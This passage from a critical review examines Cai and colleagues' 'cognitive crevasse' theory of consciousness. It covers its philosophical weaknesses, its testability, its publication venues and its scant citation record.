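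It is also hard to reconcile with transferability. The Cais say that the structure a person's history leaves behind is itself a cognitive crevasse, and that the resonance it produces cannot be replicated. Yet a viable crevasse must pass from one mind to another. Presumably the concept "pain" passes between people but the hurt does not, in which case the theory of shared concepts leaves out the hurt. Riss (2026), in *Reframing Qualia*, avoids this difficulty by starting instead with a continuous field of experience, from which people abstract qualities so that they can identify, compare and communicate them. The drawback is that he takes experience as given, whereas the Cais want to derive it.

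Pain is also the easiest case for the Cais. It is much harder to say what the blue of the sky or the sound of middle C prompts the body to do. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* treats the step from feelings such as pain and disgust to such neutral sensations as far from obvious, and the Cais' formula doesn't help with it.

Kim's work raises another difficulty for the theory. He thought a mental state could keep its causal power if it could be defined by its function and identified with the physical state that performs that function. He made an exception for qualia, because he thought no functional description captured them. The embodied meaning interface is a functional description. If it fully captures pain, then pain reduces to whatever performs that function in the body, and the theory is no longer non-reductive. If it leaves out how pain feels, the hard problem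 remains.

### Western philosophers and the Confucian source

The Cais introduce the theory to English readers almost entirely through European and American philosophy, but some of their comparisons are less exact than they seem. They liken forming a cognitive crevasse to Edmund Husserl's *epoché*, in which a philosopher sets aside the question of whether the world exists in order to study how things appear. But bottles and horses already appear as single things before anyone performs the *epoché*. A closer match is Husserl's idea of "constitution", the process by which consciousness unites many passing appearances into one object.

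The papers' link between the cell membrane and René Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" is similarly loose, because Descartes was looking for something he could not doubt, and the existence of his cell membranes was something he could doubt.

The Cais argue against Immanuel Kant, who held that experience is possible only if the mind brings certain structures to it, including causality. They reply that these structures are not innate and that life built them up through its long contact with the world. The two views are less opposed than this suggests. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz argued in 1941 that a structure could be prior to experience for each individual and still have been acquired by the species through evolution. The Cais could accept this with very little change to their own position.

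The Cais' other opponent is Daniel Dennett, whom they read as explaining the self away as an illusion. Dennett did argue in *Consciousness Explained* that the self we describe in our life stories is a useful fiction. But in the same book he traced a minimal biological self to the point when living things began to preserve themselves and so needed a boundary between themselves and everything else. This is very close to the Cais' account of the membrane, and they could reasonably have cited him as an ally.

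The word 坎陷 comes from Mou Zongsan, who appears only in the closing note on terminology. The reference list includes Hume, Kant and Dennett but nothing by Mou. English readers therefore don't learn that Mou used the word in a reply to Kant, which would have been the most natural way to introduce it.

They also miss its moral side. Yang Zebo (2023), in *再议“坎陷”* ("*Kanxian* Revisited"), separates two uses of the word in Mou. One is about how a Confucian culture could develop what it had been weak at, and the other is about how things come to exist for us. In the first use, morality steps aside and development moves downward, but only on the condition that intellect stays in the service of benevolence. Yang insists that stepping aside doesn't make morality powerless or useless. The Cais keep the downward step but drop the condition, so in their theory a concept that helps someone build a better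 weapon is as good an example of intelligence as one that helps cure a disease.

### Testable predictions

The Cais state no testable prediction in the summary. They come closest when they connect the theory to predictive coding, the idea that the brain predicts its inputs and passes on mainly the errors. They describe qualia as the "texture" of the prediction error that the brain broadcasts. Taken at face value, this implies that a perfectly predicted sensation should not feel like anything.

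The evidence is mixed. The brain dampens the touch it expects from its own movements, but a backache that someone has had for ten years still hurts, even though they can predict it very well. The Cais could say that the body has a fixed expectation of being healthy, which experience can't revise, so damage always counts as an error. This is plausible, but to make it testable they would have to say in advance which expectations are fixed. Otherwise they could explain any result.

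*A Modular Theory of Subjective Consciousness for Natural and Artificial Minds* (2025) makes a more definite claim. It also describes a mind made of specialised modules, but it ties consciousness to how strongly their outputs are integrated. Sedation should weaken this integration, and memory and influence on behaviour should weaken with it. Experimenters can test this by varying the dose of a sedative.

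One could try to draw something similar from the Cais' account of personal history. If history shapes feeling, people with very different pasts should respond to the same stimulus more differently than people with similar pasts. Researchers could test this with pain ratings and brain scans. However, a positive result would give the theory little support, because anyone who thinks people learn from experience would expect it too.

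## Where did the papers appear, and has anyone responded?

Only one of Cai's English texts on consciousness is known to have gone through peer review: the four-page paper of 2016, which was reviewed for a conference on artificial intelligence and industrial engineering. The two texts of 2025 are preprints, which authors can post without a referee's approval. As of December 2026, English-language searches have found no published reply to any of these texts. The clearest sign of international notice is the Closer To Truth entry, whose wording the Cais approved.

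### The engineering conference

The conference took place in Beijing on 20 and 21 November 2016. In their preface to the *Proceedings of the 2016 2nd International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Industrial Engineering* (Atlantis Press, 2016), the organisers describe a double-blind review with two reviewers for each submission. They accepted 126 of more than 450 papers, or less than 28%.

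This is the organisers' own account, and it is harder to check now that the conference's website has gone, as Atlantis Press notes on its page for the proceedings. The organisers write that a third reviewer read any paper on which the first two disagreed, but also that they accepted only papers that every reviewer approved. Under the second rule, one rejection would have been enough to exclude a paper, so the third reviewer would have had nothing to decide. The organisers probably meant that the third reviewer broke the tie, which is a reasonable way to run a conference but would mean that some papers were accepted over a reviewer's objection.

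The reviewers' expertise matters, and the other papers in the volume may indicate what it was. The contents list of Atlantis Press' *2nd International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Industrial Engineering (AIIE2016)* (2016) places Cai's paper under "Artificial Neural Networks and Application", between a paper on a prediction method that uses wavelet neural networks and one on recognising faces in low-resolution images. Other papers deal with pests in stored grain, damage to suspension bridges and the tracing of meat products. The closest to Cai's subject are probably two papers on brain research, one of which is about decoding brain scans.

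Reviewers from these fields could judge a face-recognition algorithm, but few would have had training in arguments about free will. A philosopher would probably have asked what pushes the universe one way or the other at a saddle point, a question the abstract leaves open. The organisers also seem to have been relaxed about scope, since they accepted a paper on "faithfulness" after "deconstructing centeredness" and put it under data mining. So the acceptance of Cai's paper is weak evidence that its argument is sound. The paper's brevity shouldn't count against it, because every paper in its section is three to six pages long.

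The publisher's name is weak evidence of how well the papers were reviewed. Atlantis Press currently leaves the review of individual papers to conference organisers and volume editors, at least under its policy for another series, *Atlantis Highlights in Engineering*. The arrangement seems to have been similar in 2016, since the organisers refer to "our international reviewers" in the preface.

Review at Atlantis conferences has sometimes failed badly. In April 2020 someone alerted the publisher to fake articles on its platform, mostly in computer science and engineering, written by SCIgen, a program that generates technical-sounding nonsense. "Decoupling the World Wide Web from Redundancy in the Internet", listed in Atlantis Press' *Advances in Computer Science Research*, was one of the retracted papers. Cai's paper appeared in a different series, and nothing connects his conference with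 the fakes. But publication in an Atlantis proceedings volume doesn't prove that a competent person read the paper.

### The preprints on PhilPapers

Both of the Cais' 2025 texts are on PhilArchive, the archive of uploaded papers at PhilPapers, which is mainly an index of philosophy published elsewhere. David Bourget and David Chalmers, who direct PhilPapers, announced the archive's new name in *PhilArchive*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. They wrote that uploads are not peer reviewed, but are vetted for "minimal standards of quality and relevance" to prevent abuse.

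PhilArchive's written rules are also broad. Under its *Content Policy and Code of Conduct*, submissions should be of "professional quality", and work from outside philosophy is welcome if it crosses disciplines or would interest philosophers. This vetting keeps out spam, but the Cais would not have had to answer Jaegwon Kim's argument against downward causation to pass it. A referee at a philosophy journal would very likely have required them to.

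The Cais' preprint on qualia offers a solution to the hard problem, which Chalmers named, and it is in an archive that he helps direct. Its presence there doesn't indicate that he has read it, because the archive already held 27,000 works when he and Bourget relaunched it.

English web searches for the two titles found no journal version of either preprint. One could exist under another title, since authors often rename papers during review. The Cais may also have a submission under consideration, which can easily take a year at a philosophy journal. PhilArchive lets authors post revised versions, so citations of the preprints should include the date of the version used.

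### Citations and replies

Searches of English-language web pages for the 2016 paper's title and DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give an article) found no work that cites it, and neither did one search of the preprint server arXiv. These searches did not cover Crossref, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar or Google Scholar, the main free services that count citations, so the number of citations is unknown and may not be zero.

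These services would probably give different citation counts. Crossref takes reference lists from publishers and matches the references to DOIs. It could miss citations in a Chinese journal whose publisher submits no lists, and it would have trouble matching citations of the Cais' preprints, for which Closer To Truth gives PhilPapers links and no DOIs. Google Scholar searches the web more widely and includes theses and preprints, but also duplicates and papers that no editor has checked. A low count in Crossref would therefore be weaker evidence of neglect than a low count in Google Scholar.

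Any citation count also needs to separate the Cais' own citations from other people's. Cai published steadily on blockchains and data security between 2018 and 2023, and he could have cited the consciousness paper in any of those articles. His 2021 article on blockchain as an ethical rule for strong AI is the obvious one to check first. If most of the citations were his own, they would show that he still relied on the paper, but not that it had influenced anyone else.

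The 2025 preprints have one known citation each, in the Closer To Truth entry. The Cais verified that entry and probably wrote part of it, so these are best treated as self-citations. The entry doesn't direct readers to anyone else's discussion of the theory.

The English searches also found no review or critique of the papers. Nobody has yet searched in Chinese for replies to them, which is a serious gap because Cai works in China and also writes in Chinese. A search for 认知坎陷 would probably find some discussion of the theory. But a Chinese scholar disputing the theory would most likely cite Cai's Chinese publications, so the reference lists would have to be checked for the English titles to tell whether a critique responds to these papers.

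The lack of replies is stronger evidence of a small readership for the 2016 paper than for the preprints. Ten years is long enough for a paper with many English-speaking readers to leave some trace that an ordinary web search can find, so this one has probably had few. The preprints are little more than a year old, so even a prompt reply might not be in print yet.

### The Closer To Truth catalogue

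Closer To Truth, a series on science and philosophy with its own website, has aired on American public television since 2000. Its creator and host, Robert Lawrence Kuhn, has a doctorate in neurophysiology and has discussed consciousness with more than 200 scientists and philosophers. His 2024 survey of theories of consciousness takes up 142 pages in the journal *Progress in Biophysics and Molecular Biology*.

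Kuhn describes his task as "collect and categorize, not assess and adjudicate". He lets the supporters of each theory describe it and adds criticism only where it clarifies the theory. He arranges the theories roughly from most to least physical, an order he calls arbitrary. A theory's place among the non-reductive physicalists therefore reflects its authors' beliefs about mind and matter, not the quality of their arguments.

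Kuhn does require a theory to be sufficiently distinct from the others, and its explanation must clear what he calls "an arbitrary hurdle of rationality or conceivability". He would like to include every contemporary theory that can clear it, and he insists on rationality and clear argument even for theories that science can't test. He invites readers to tell him about theories he has missed, and viewers around the world send him their own. He considers them all, though he admits he skims most of them, and he finds some coherent and a few original. It's unclear from the entry whether the Cais sent in their theory or someone at Closer To Truth found it.

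Inclusion in Kuhn's survey is therefore good evidence that someone outside China noticed the theory and thought it coherent and distinctive enough to list. Most theories of consciousness by computer scientists don't get that much recognition. The entry also gives English readers a short, free summary. Inclusion is much weaker evidence that the theory is true, because Kuhn would also have listed a coherent theory that he thought was false, and many of the theories he lists must be false, since they contradict one another.

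The journal's acceptance of Kuhn's survey doesn't support the Cais' work either, because its reviewers did not assess the 2025 entry. The journal accepted the survey in December 2023 and published it online the next month, more than a year and a half before the Cais verified their summary.

The word "Verified" beside the entry's title means that the Cais confirmed the summary as an accurate account of their views, not that anyone tested the theory. If anything, authors' approval makes a summary less likely to include damaging objections.

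Some entries in the catalogue include criticism. Closer To Truth's *Feinberg and Mallatt’s Ancient Origins of Consciousness* covers the proposal that consciousness arose 520 to 560 million years ago, when the first complex brains evolved. One of its key points, headed "Challenges & Tensions", is that critics doubt that basic responses to a stimulus amount to genuine consciousness. The Cais' list of key points has no such heading. There may have been no published criticism in English, or the editors may not use the same headings for every theory.

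A similar doubt applies to the Cais' claim that the first self existed in a single cell, which has no brain. An independent assessor would have raised it.

### Were the papers hard to find?

Cai's choice of venues and his changing vocabulary probably reduced his readership, though no source says so. Philosophers of consciousness have little reason to look through the proceedings of an industrial engineering conference, and the engineers who attended had little reason to cite a paper on free will. The titles also make the papers harder to find. For example, a search for "The Beginning and Evolution of Consciousness" without quotation marks is likely to bury the paper among thousands of other works on the subject that use the same words.

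The keywords also make it harder to connect the 2016 paper with the 2025 summary. Cai and colleagues chose "the skin brain hypothesis", "the proto-consciousness", "Self", "free will" and "hard problem" in 2016. Only "Self" and "hard problem" are also prominent in the summary, and both are too common to lead a reader from one text to the other. Someone who learned the word "canxian" from Closer To Truth and searched for it would probably never reach the 2016 paper. The entry's reference list doesn't include the paper either.

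The 2016 paper is open access and the preprints are free, so lack of access did not keep people from responding. People may also have found the papers and seen no need to reply. A four-page paper on the origin of the self, free will and the limits of machines has little room for argument, and specialists tend to ignore claims made without a detailed one. The 2025 preprints will be a better test of how much the venue mattered, because they are posted where philosophers look.
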